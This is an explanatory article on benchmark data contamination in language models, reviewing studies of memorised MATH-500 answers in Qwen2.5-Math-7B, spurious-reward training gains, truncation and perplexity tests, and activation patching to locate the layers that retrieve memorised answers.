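# Locating memorised benchmark answers inside fine-tuned language models, and using the location to detect or correct data contamination

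## Contaminated benchmarks and where a model could keep an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare language models. Its scores are informative only if the models were not trained on the questions. Data contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and researchers cannot tell from the score which it did. They have therefore begun to look inside such models for the layers and neurons that retrieve memorised answers, hoping to detect contamination or correct the inflated scores.

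The study closest to the whole question is *Spurious Rewards Paradox* by Yan, Li and colleagues (ICML 2026). They traced recalled answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, to a band of middle and later layers, then raised and lowered benchmark accuracy by scaling a few neurons there.

### One question and several kinds of contamination

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, which has seven divisors above 1. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of the problem, which breaks off at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the problem word for word, wrote out a full solution and ended with 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B continued the same fragment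 with a different question and got a different answer. The fragment doesn't mention 2²⁴, so the problem was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

That is verbatim contamination, and it occurs even when developers try to filter it out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the data for one training stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

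Paraphrases are harder to detect. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item that is worded differently from a test item but teaches a model enough to solve it. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains another function that does this by a different method and shares almost no lines of code. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Together, standard decontamination filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. However, this definition of a duplicate is broad, and flattening a list is such a common exercise that its duplicates may not come from the benchmark.

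When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which was not in the tuning data. An audit that searched the model for a stored answer to each improved question would find none for the second half.

Translating a benchmark can hide contamination from checks that look for memorised text. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained LLaMA3-8B on a Spanish version of the test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and then tested it in English. Its accuracy rose from 63.82% to 80.62%, compared with 98.01% after training on the English originals. On a check of how much of the English answer choices a model could reproduce, the English-trained model scored 73.34%, but the Spanish-trained model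 scored only 2.41%, lower than the untouched model's 10.02%.

Contamination also differs by the stage at which it enters. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination, and says it can enter during pretraining, during fine-tuning or after deployment. It can also enter during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the traces probably differ by stage, since pretraining maximises the likelihood of text while reinforcement learning maximises a reward. In its experiments, a detector for the reinforcement-learning stage worked much better on items with a weak pretraining signal. Internal traces of contamination from one stage may therefore be unreliable for detecting contamination from another.

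### Storing an answer and using it

Qwen's completion of the question is strong evidence that the question was in its training data, but it does not prove that the model recalled the answer, 7, from memory. After completing the question, the model could have worked out the answer by counting the divisors.

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, were the first to measure storing and using separately. They pretrained BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, including one part of the test set. They then fine-tuned it on the task's training examples and compared test items that it had seen in pretraining with items that it had not:

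- mem = accuracy at filling in the masked label, seen minus unseen, before fine-tuning
- expl = accuracy at the task itself, seen minus unseen, after fine-tuning

With 200 copies of a sentiment dataset in the pretraining text, mem reached 60% and expl almost 40%. In another run, with 100 copies among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, mem was 15% and expl under 1%, which means the model had stored labels but made almost no use of them. When the contaminated text came in the first third of pretraining, expl exceeded mem, so the masked-label test had missed some of what the model retained. Magar and Schwartz therefore treat mem as a lower bound on memorisation. Their models were small and their tasks had two to five possible labels, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern model solving algebra, but the distinction between storing an answer and using it still applies.

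Whether a model uses a memorised answer can also depend on the exact wording of the problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on text that included many copies of the test set of MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 was drawn. Accuracy approached its ceiling at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of an uncontaminated model, close to zero. The solutions were still somewhere in the weights, but the new wording did not retrieve them.

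### The parts of a transformer that could hold an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

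A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that details such as "2²⁴" can reach the position where the answer is due. Its feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP computes

MLP(x) = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

where x is the residual-stream vector coming in. Each pair kᵢ, wᵢ belongs to one MLP neuron. The activation kᵢ is a single number that depends on x, and the value vector wᵢ is fixed once training ends.

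Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this sum as a lookup. Each neuron has a second fixed vector, its key, which responds to some pattern in the input. The better x matches the key, the larger kᵢ becomes and the more of wᵢ enters the stream. (Yan and colleagues use "key" for the number kᵢ itself. Here kᵢ is always the activation.)

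A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers, the first favouring the token "7" and the second favouring "8", which is what one gets by forgetting to exclude n = 1. Three neurons respond to the question:

| Neuron | Activation kᵢ | Value vector wᵢ | Contribution kᵢwᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
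| Sum | | | (2.5, 1) |

The block favours "7". If an experimenter cuts the first activation from 1.5 to 0.5, that neuron contributes (1, 0), the sum becomes (0.5, 1), and the block favours "8". The weights have not changed, so w₁ still points to "7". Steering a model by its neurons works the same way, with thousands of neurons per layer instead of three.

Real neurons resemble this only in part. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 training snippets that activated each key most. The students found a shared pattern for every key. In the upper layers, the value vector's top-ranked token matched the actual next word of the key's top snippet for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token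 was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. A memorised answer of 7 is therefore more likely to come from many neurons together than from one.

### What further training can do to a stored answer

Developers pretrain a base model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it. The fine-tuning method affects what happens to an answer already in the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on worked examples. The model learns to predict the tokens of a given solution, and in full SFT every weight can change. This can bring back a memorised answer that later training had hidden. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets, MBPP and the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, for models of up to 4 billion parameters. By the end, the contaminated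 models scored about the same as otherwise identical clean models. After SFT on uncontaminated training questions, the contaminated models scored higher again, by more than 2 points in all but one case, and only on the contaminated benchmarks. SFT can also overwrite memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that SFT on MATH's training questions lowered a model's loss on the test questions if pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of them, and raised it if there had been more. In code models, according to *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), large-scale fine-tuning eliminated the effect of pretraining contamination, while a brief run on 500 samples left it visible. The first study compares a contaminated model with a clean one and the second compares one model before and after SFT, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they show that the direction of the effect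 cannot be assumed.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. An answer already in W stays there, and the correction can only make it easier or harder to reach. LoRA also seems to store less of the new data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, report significantly less memorisation than with full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a reduction of up to tenfold, though some memorisation remains. A model's benchmark score can still be inflated even if it recalls less text. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*,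 used LoRA to train four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions. One of them, Mistral-7B, improved from 57.7% to 69.0% accuracy on the English originals.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at a question instead of imitating a given solution, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely. Suppose a base model reaches 7 in 2 of 16 attempts at the question about 2²⁴. The average reward is 0.125, and training strengthens whatever produced the two successes, whether that was counting divisors or recall. RLVR could therefore make an occasional recall reliable without teaching the model any new answer. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that GRPO on clean questions also reopened the contamination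 gap, but part of the advantage carried over to uncontaminated benchmarks, whereas after SFT it did not. There is little direct evidence on memorisation. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite a study of code models in which data memorised during fine-tuning mostly survived later reinforcement learning from human feedback, while little of the reinforcement-learning data was memorised. Yan and colleagues examine a case in which scores rose under a spurious reward, one that does not track correctness.

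### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Someone auditing a tuned model might conclude that a signal correlates with memorisation, that a component causes the model to retrieve a memorised answer, or that a signal identifies contamination in a model of unknown history. It is easy to treat evidence for one of these conclusions as evidence for another.

To show a correlation, an auditor needs questions whose status is known and a signal that separates memorised questions from others better than chance, tested on questions not used to fit it. Yan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream to distinguish wrong-to-right questions (the base model fails, the tuned model succeeds) from stable ones that both models answer correctly. The probe separated the two groups best in the middle layers. However, the wrong-to-right label is only a stand-in for memorisation,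 since a model may also have learned to solve a question that it used to fail. Abbas and colleagues used the model's outputs instead, measuring how often it gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen3-1.7B, agreement rose from 9.0% without exposure to 79.9% with half of the translated questions in training. For Mistral-7B, agreement changed only modestly despite a large gain in accuracy. A model can also be consistent across languages for reasons unrelated to contamination, and Abbas and colleagues explicitly decline to call the measure a test of whether an item was in the training data.

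To show that a component causes an answer, the experimenter has to change the component and see whether the answer changes. A probe isn't enough, because it can detect information in a layer even if later layers don't use it. One method is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run or model into another; others reset weights to their base values or scale neurons, as in the toy example. Controls matter as much as the effect, because the experimenter may only have damaged something the model needs for mathematics in general. Changing other components in the same way should have less effect, and the model should still solve questions that it can answer without recall.

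Detecting contamination in an unknown model requires yet another kind of evidence. The auditor has to set a threshold in advance, test it on models other than those used to find the signal, and report false alarms. The contaminated and clean test questions must be impossible to tell apart by their text alone, because if the clean ones are newer, the detector may be picking up dates or style. Yan and colleagues propose an audit that meets some of these requirements. It sets a threshold using control questions and intervenes only on prompts whose probe score exceeds it. But they ran it on the model that had supplied the probe, which Wu and colleagues had already shown to be contaminated.

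A detector does not strictly need a causal explanation, since a harmless by-product of memorisation could be enough if it were reliable. A causal result also does not provide a detector, because knowing which neurons matter in one Qwen model does not give a detection threshold for a model with different layers and training data. The form of the contamination can also make a method fail. Abbas and colleagues tested Min-K%++, an established detector that looks for unusually confident token probabilities, on models they had trained on Arabic MMLU. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, was between 0.33 and 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

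## Checking whether a gain comes from memorised answers

An audit starts by checking why the score rose, before anyone looks inside the model. The model may be recalling more answers, solving more problems, or presenting answers in the form the grader expects. If recall isn't the cause, a search for the layers that retrieve memorised answers will locate something else and mislabel it. The test case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 after training with rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct.

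### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on a separate set of mathematics problems. They varied only the rule for which attempts received a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
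| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The base model's most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so whatever raised the model's score must already have been in the model. The pattern across benchmarks suggests that the model had memorised answers. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Under spurious rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly showed little change or got worse.

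Shao and colleagues instead point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python in the middle of a solution, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the output. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

With code in 65% of answers, the two accuracies average 49.4%, exactly the starting score. With code in every answer, accuracy would be 60.9%. So, as a rough estimate, the switch to code would have added at most 11.5 points if each kind of answer had kept its accuracy. That is about half the gain from random rewards. The switch may explain part of that gain, but accuracy must also have risen for some other reason.

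In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the growth of such habits to GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its old one and ignores any push that would take this ratio further outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so inside the range the pushes cancel on average. Outside the range, only pushes back toward it count.

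Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies and the net effect is to push the probability up. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it doesn't get this upward push. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already gives a high probability, which could be a habit of writing code or a memorised answer.

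Part of the gain may come from measuring the base model under a poor prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao's team, with official or standardised evaluations, and they argue that the discrepancies call the claimed improvements into question. An auditor should therefore measure the base model under its best prompt before explaining any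 gain.

### Truncated questions and fresh arithmetic

To test for memorisation directly, Wu and colleagues truncated every question in six benchmarks, as they had the one about 2²⁴, and had the models continue the text. They scored each continuation by exact match and by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. They also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60% of each question.

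| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact match | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ROUGE-L | Llama3.1-8B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60% | 78.06 | 3.80% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17% | 70.25 | 0.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00% | 55.31 | 0.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.00% | 34.88 | 0.00% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.37% | 31.22 | 0.00% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.00% | 32.78 | 0.00% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%, so mathematical skill alone cannot explain Qwen's MATH-500 result.

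Completion rates depend partly on how much of the question the model sees. With 80% of the question visible, Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 word for word, although it was released before the competition took place. Many AIME problems end by asking for a sum such as m + n, so a model can guess the ending. Guessing is harder when only 60% or 40% is visible, and at 40% Qwen still completed 39.2% of MATH-500. Questions that a model has never seen also normally score about 30 on ROUGE-L, because mathematics problems share so much phrasing.

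These tests show that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but not that spurious training raised the score by making Qwen recall more of it. To test this, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen could not have seen, so they wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, holding back 300 of each for validation.

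The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have given it little to learn from. The "correct" reward was therefore graded:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b the true one and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which shrank as the problems went from five steps to ten. When the reward was inverted, performance collapsed.

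Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical ability and leaves contamination as the explanation. The evidence for that is limited, because RandomCalculation's problems differ from those in MATH-500 in difficulty and type, as well as in being new. They argue that, because of clipping, random rewards help only where the model is already confident, and the model's typical token probability on ten-step arithmetic was about 0.5. Random rewards might therefore have produced a gain on new problems that Qwen found easy. The experiment shows that spurious rewards do not help on hard, unseen arithmetic, but it leaves open how much of the 21.4-point gain came from recall.

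### Before and after tuning

Yan and colleagues repeated the truncation test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after spurious training, and analysed the wrong-to-right questions separately. On MATH-500 and MinervaMath, both ROUGE-L and answer accuracy rose sharply for these questions after tuning. There was no clear improvement on LiveMathBench, their clean benchmark, or on any benchmark for their control models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The rise in answer accuracy is partly due to selection, since these questions were chosen because the tuned model answers them correctly. The rise in ROUGE-L is better evidence, because the selection doesn't require the model to reproduce the question's wording.

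Their second test uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a given text. For an answer Y of T tokens following a prompt X,

PPL(Y | X) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two tokens of an answer, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. If training raises both probabilities to 0.8, perplexity falls to 1.25.

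Yan and colleagues computed perplexity at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150 of training with incorrect rewards, once for the answer alone and once for the full text. On MATH-500, Qwen's answer perplexity fell steadily while its full-text perplexity rose. Both measures rose in LLaMA and OLMo. Qwen's perplexity was higher on LiveMathBench than on any other benchmark throughout. Yan and colleagues call the divergence between Qwen's answer and full-text perplexity the "Perplexity Paradox". They interpret it as a sign that the model lost some of its general language ability in exchange for a direct route from prompt to memorised answer.

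Each half of the divergence can also occur without memorisation. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's attempts but never trains it to predict the question, so its predictions of question text can drift. Answer perplexity falls whenever a model becomes more confident in answers it already tends to give, whether it remembers them or works them out.

The controls don't rule this out, because they differ from the test case in ability as well as in contamination. OLMo-2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, so it gave few correct answers whose probability training could raise. LiveMathBench is so hard for Qwen that even the tuned model scores only 21%, and any model tends to assign low probability to correct answers to hard questions. A fairer comparison would use a strong model that was not trained on MATH-500, or new problems that are equally easy.

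### What a wrong-to-right label means

Later experiments that try to locate memorised answers inside a model need each question to be labelled as leaked or not. Yan and colleagues label a question as leaked if the model answers it wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards, and they compare these questions with stable ones. This way of labelling has several weaknesses.

The first is chance. If the base model and the tuned model each solve a question in half of their attempts, and each gets one attempt, the question has a 25% chance of landing in the wrong-to-right group even though tuning changed nothing. Running the models again reveals such cases, and Yan and colleagues' layer experiments provide a second run. On the questions they label as leaked, the base model scores 78% and the tuned model 98% for MATH-500, and 50% and 88% for MinervaMath. If the labels were stable, the base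 model would score close to zero on both sets.

Yan and colleagues interpret the 78% as contamination that the base model could already use. It could equally mean that the base model could already solve most of these problems and happened to fail them when they were labelled. A difference in prompts between the two runs could also have added to the effect, because Qwen is very sensitive to its template. Under either interpretation, tuning accounts for only 20 of the 98 points.

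A model can genuinely go from a wrong answer to a right one without having memorised it. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly under spurious training, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to format its solutions better and to use abilities it already had. This is plausible, but a model that formats its solutions better on LiveMathBench will also do so on MATH-500, so some of the MATH-500 questions labelled as leaked must have improved for the same reason.

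Whether a benchmark is labelled contaminated can depend on the test used, as MinervaMath shows. Yan and colleagues chose it as a contaminated benchmark because it and MATH-500 showed the largest shifts under spurious training. In Wu and colleagues' truncation test, however, Qwen completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 questions, and the ROUGE-L score was slightly lower than for LiveMathBench. The paper on LogitTrace, a contamination detector, treats MinervaMath as clean. The truncation test detects only verbatim exposure, so it can't rule out that the model saw the problems in paraphrase or translation. But if MinervaMath is clean, spurious rewards can produce a large gain without memorised answers, and any circuit found using the MinervaMath questions that changed from wrong to right is not a circuit for recall.

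Reading the model's solutions doesn't settle whether a gain comes from memorised answers either. To illustrate retrieval, Yan and colleagues use a MATH-500 question that they call an obvious case of leakage. It gives the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and asks for a + b. In the run they present as successful retrieval, the model correctly divides by 2, adds 1, gets −1 < x < 5 and answers 4. In the run they present as failed retrieval, it adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, and answers 3. An algebra slip seems to explain the difference between the runs at least as well as a failure to recall the answer does.

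The model may still have retrieved the answer, because a written derivation need not be what produced it. The same appendix contains a more convincing example of retrieval, from a run in which the experimenters amplified selected neurons. The model was asked for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers. It gave made-up partial sums that rise past 2 and end at 2.519, then stated that they converge to 2, which is the correct answer but cannot have come from the written work. Labels based on such contradictions would be stronger than labels based on a change in score, but they would cover far fewer questions.

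### Explanations that do not need memorised answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, attribute the gains to training dynamics. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. Clipping does lower the model's entropy, making its outputs less varied and more confident, but that alone doesn't improve accuracy, since a model can become more confident in wrong answers.

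Chen and colleagues explain the gains from random rewards by how often those rewards go to wrong answers. If 14 of a model's 16 attempts at a question are correct, a coin flip will reward one wrong attempt on average. If only 4 are correct, it will reward six. Random rewards therefore do less damage to strong models, which are more likely to improve. Chen and colleagues report gains for Llama and QwQ models as well as for Qwen-Math, at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Contamination can hardly explain the Llama gain, because Llama completed almost none of MATH-500 from fragments. The QwQ gain is weaker evidence, because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

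This conflicts with the results of Shao and colleagues, whose Llama models gained little or nothing. Some of the difference may arise because Chen and colleagues include distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's outputs. They also evaluate mainly on MATH-500, so their Qwen results can't separate ability from recall. The argument about damage better explains why a strong model survives random rewards than why its accuracy rises by 20 points. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to the training algorithm and evaluation artefacts.

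The strongest evidence against memorisation as the sole explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, so there were no published answers to memorise, and held back 200 for testing. They then trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards. Some checkpoints came from mid-training, a stage in which the developers switch to selected, task-focused data. One from shortly after the start of that stage rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Mean changes across twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 points to this checkpoint's +26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

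In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and again gave random rewards. The best of 32 runs raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%, and the best of eight runs raised Qwen2.5-7B's from about 44% to 91.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run of either model gained more than 10 percentage points. So spurious rewards can greatly raise a Qwen model's accuracy on new problems if the problems are easy enough, although in OLMo-2 the average change under these prompts was slightly negative.

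Chen and colleagues propose that the quality of a model's attempts explains the gains. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. Their best runs ended at 9.5% and 80.0%, respectively. On attempts written by the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 points for the earlier checkpoint and 13.7 for the later one. Because both checkpoints were rewarded for the same wrong attempts, Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model being trained. They call the relevant property "reachability", which is how far a given amount of training can take a model from its current state.

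A few runs largely determine these averages. With the earlier checkpoint's attempts, the later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one in only six of the 16 pairs and less in nine, and the difference in gains is not statistically significant. The later checkpoint's median run ended at 11.5%, below its starting point. The later checkpoint did change more than the earlier one, counting both gains and losses, and that difference passed the planned test.

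The scoring method also affects the measured gain. The earlier checkpoint often answered the question and then invented a new one, and the grader could mistake a number in the invented text for the answer. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first answer, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the later one started at 14.5%. Training on the earlier checkpoint's attempts then lowered the earlier checkpoint's score to 28.8% on average and raised the later one's to 38.4%. The two checkpoints still respond differently to training, but the usual score measures both arithmetic and whether the model stops after answering.

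This experiment trained without clipping, and one run still reached 80%, so clipping isn't necessary for large gains. The word problems were new, but memory of that type of problem may still help a model that hasn't stored the particular answers. OLMo-2's mid-training data included material in the style of GSM8K, and the checkpoints that responded to random rewards are those that had been trained on some of it.

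### An observation that would separate the accounts

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in reinforcement learning, calls the question open and notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination explains why Qwen completes MATH-500 questions from fragments, and probably why it gained more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. The two AIME sets are the closest these studies come to a matched comparison, since they are from the same competition a year apart. However, each set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the two gains differ by about two to three problems. Contamination does not explain the gains on Mao and colleagues' synthetic problems, or on MinervaMath if that benchmark is clean. Training dynamics and reachability can account for gains on new problems, but neither explains why a benchmark's age should matter. Qwen's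 21.4-point gain probably has more than one cause, and none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

A better test would give every MATH-500 question a twin with the same wording and different numbers. For the inequality above, changing the 8 to 18 makes the correct answer 9 instead of 4. If spurious training improves recall, accuracy should rise on the originals and much less on the twins, and the tuned model should answer 4 to the altered question more often than the base model does. If training brings out a skill or a format, originals and twins should improve about equally. Unlike LiveMathBench or RandomCalculation, the twins would keep difficulty nearly constant. The experiment would need many training runs, because Mao and colleagues' results vary so much, and it would have to test the base model under its best prompt. Even then, the originals might differ from their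 twins in some way other than exposure, and only inserting test items into the training data at random would rule that out.

The same design would give better labels for the search inside the model. An auditor would use the same prompt to sample many answers to each question before and after tuning, rather than one answer each time. A question would count as a likely case of recall only if its success rate clearly rose after tuning, the base model could complete its text from a fragment, and its twin did not also improve.

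## Finding the layers that cause the memorised answer

Once an auditor has questions that a model probably answers from memory, they can look for the layers that cause those answers. Activation patching tests this by copying an internal activation from a run that produces the answer into a run that does not. If the second run then produces the answer, the copied activation was enough to cause it in that setting.

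### The patching procedure

Activation patching usually compares two prompts in one model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". The experimenter stores the activations from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" twice, once unchanged and once with a single component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model outputs "Paris" only with the replacement, that component is probably important for the answer.

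To study fine-tuning, an experimenter can keep the prompt and compare two models. The base and tuned models have the same architecture, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other. The steps are then as follows:

1. Choose the source run, here the tuned model, and the target run, here the base model, and give both the same question.
2. Run the source and cache the activation of one component, such as the MLP output of layer 19.
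3. Run the target and replace its own activation at that place with the cached one.
4. Let the target generate its answer.
5. Score the answer, compare it with those of the two unpatched models, and repeat for every layer.

Step 4 is harder for mathematics than for the Eiffel Tower example, because the answer comes at the end of a long written solution. The two models soon generate different text, so a cached activation from the source may correspond to words the target never generated. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) patches the stored vectors that attention uses to access earlier tokens. When it patches the answer as well as the prompt, it runs both models on every token as the target generates it, so the source's vectors are always computed from the target's own text.

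Researchers often express the result as a fraction of the difference between the two models:

recovery = (patched − base) / (tuned − base)

Each term is a score on the same questions. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the base model's score unchanged and 1 if it raises that score to the tuned model's.

In an invented example, the base model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and the tuned model answers 80. Patching the tuned model's layer-19 MLP output into the base model raises its score to 70, so recovery is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. If a patch at layer 25 lowers the base model's score to 30, recovery there is −0.25. Recoveries at different layers need not add up to 1. Layer 10 might also give 0.75 on its own, so a recovery of 0.75 at layer 19 does not mean that layer holds three quarters of the mechanism.

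### Choices that change the result

When an experimenter compares two prompts, the result can depend on how they make the one that does not yield the answer. Zhang and Nanda tested two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They either swapped the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, or added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. With noise, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects.

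Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training. They found some evidence for this in a smaller GPT-2 model, on a task that requires picking the correct one of two names. On ordinary prompts, the attention heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. On noised prompts, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

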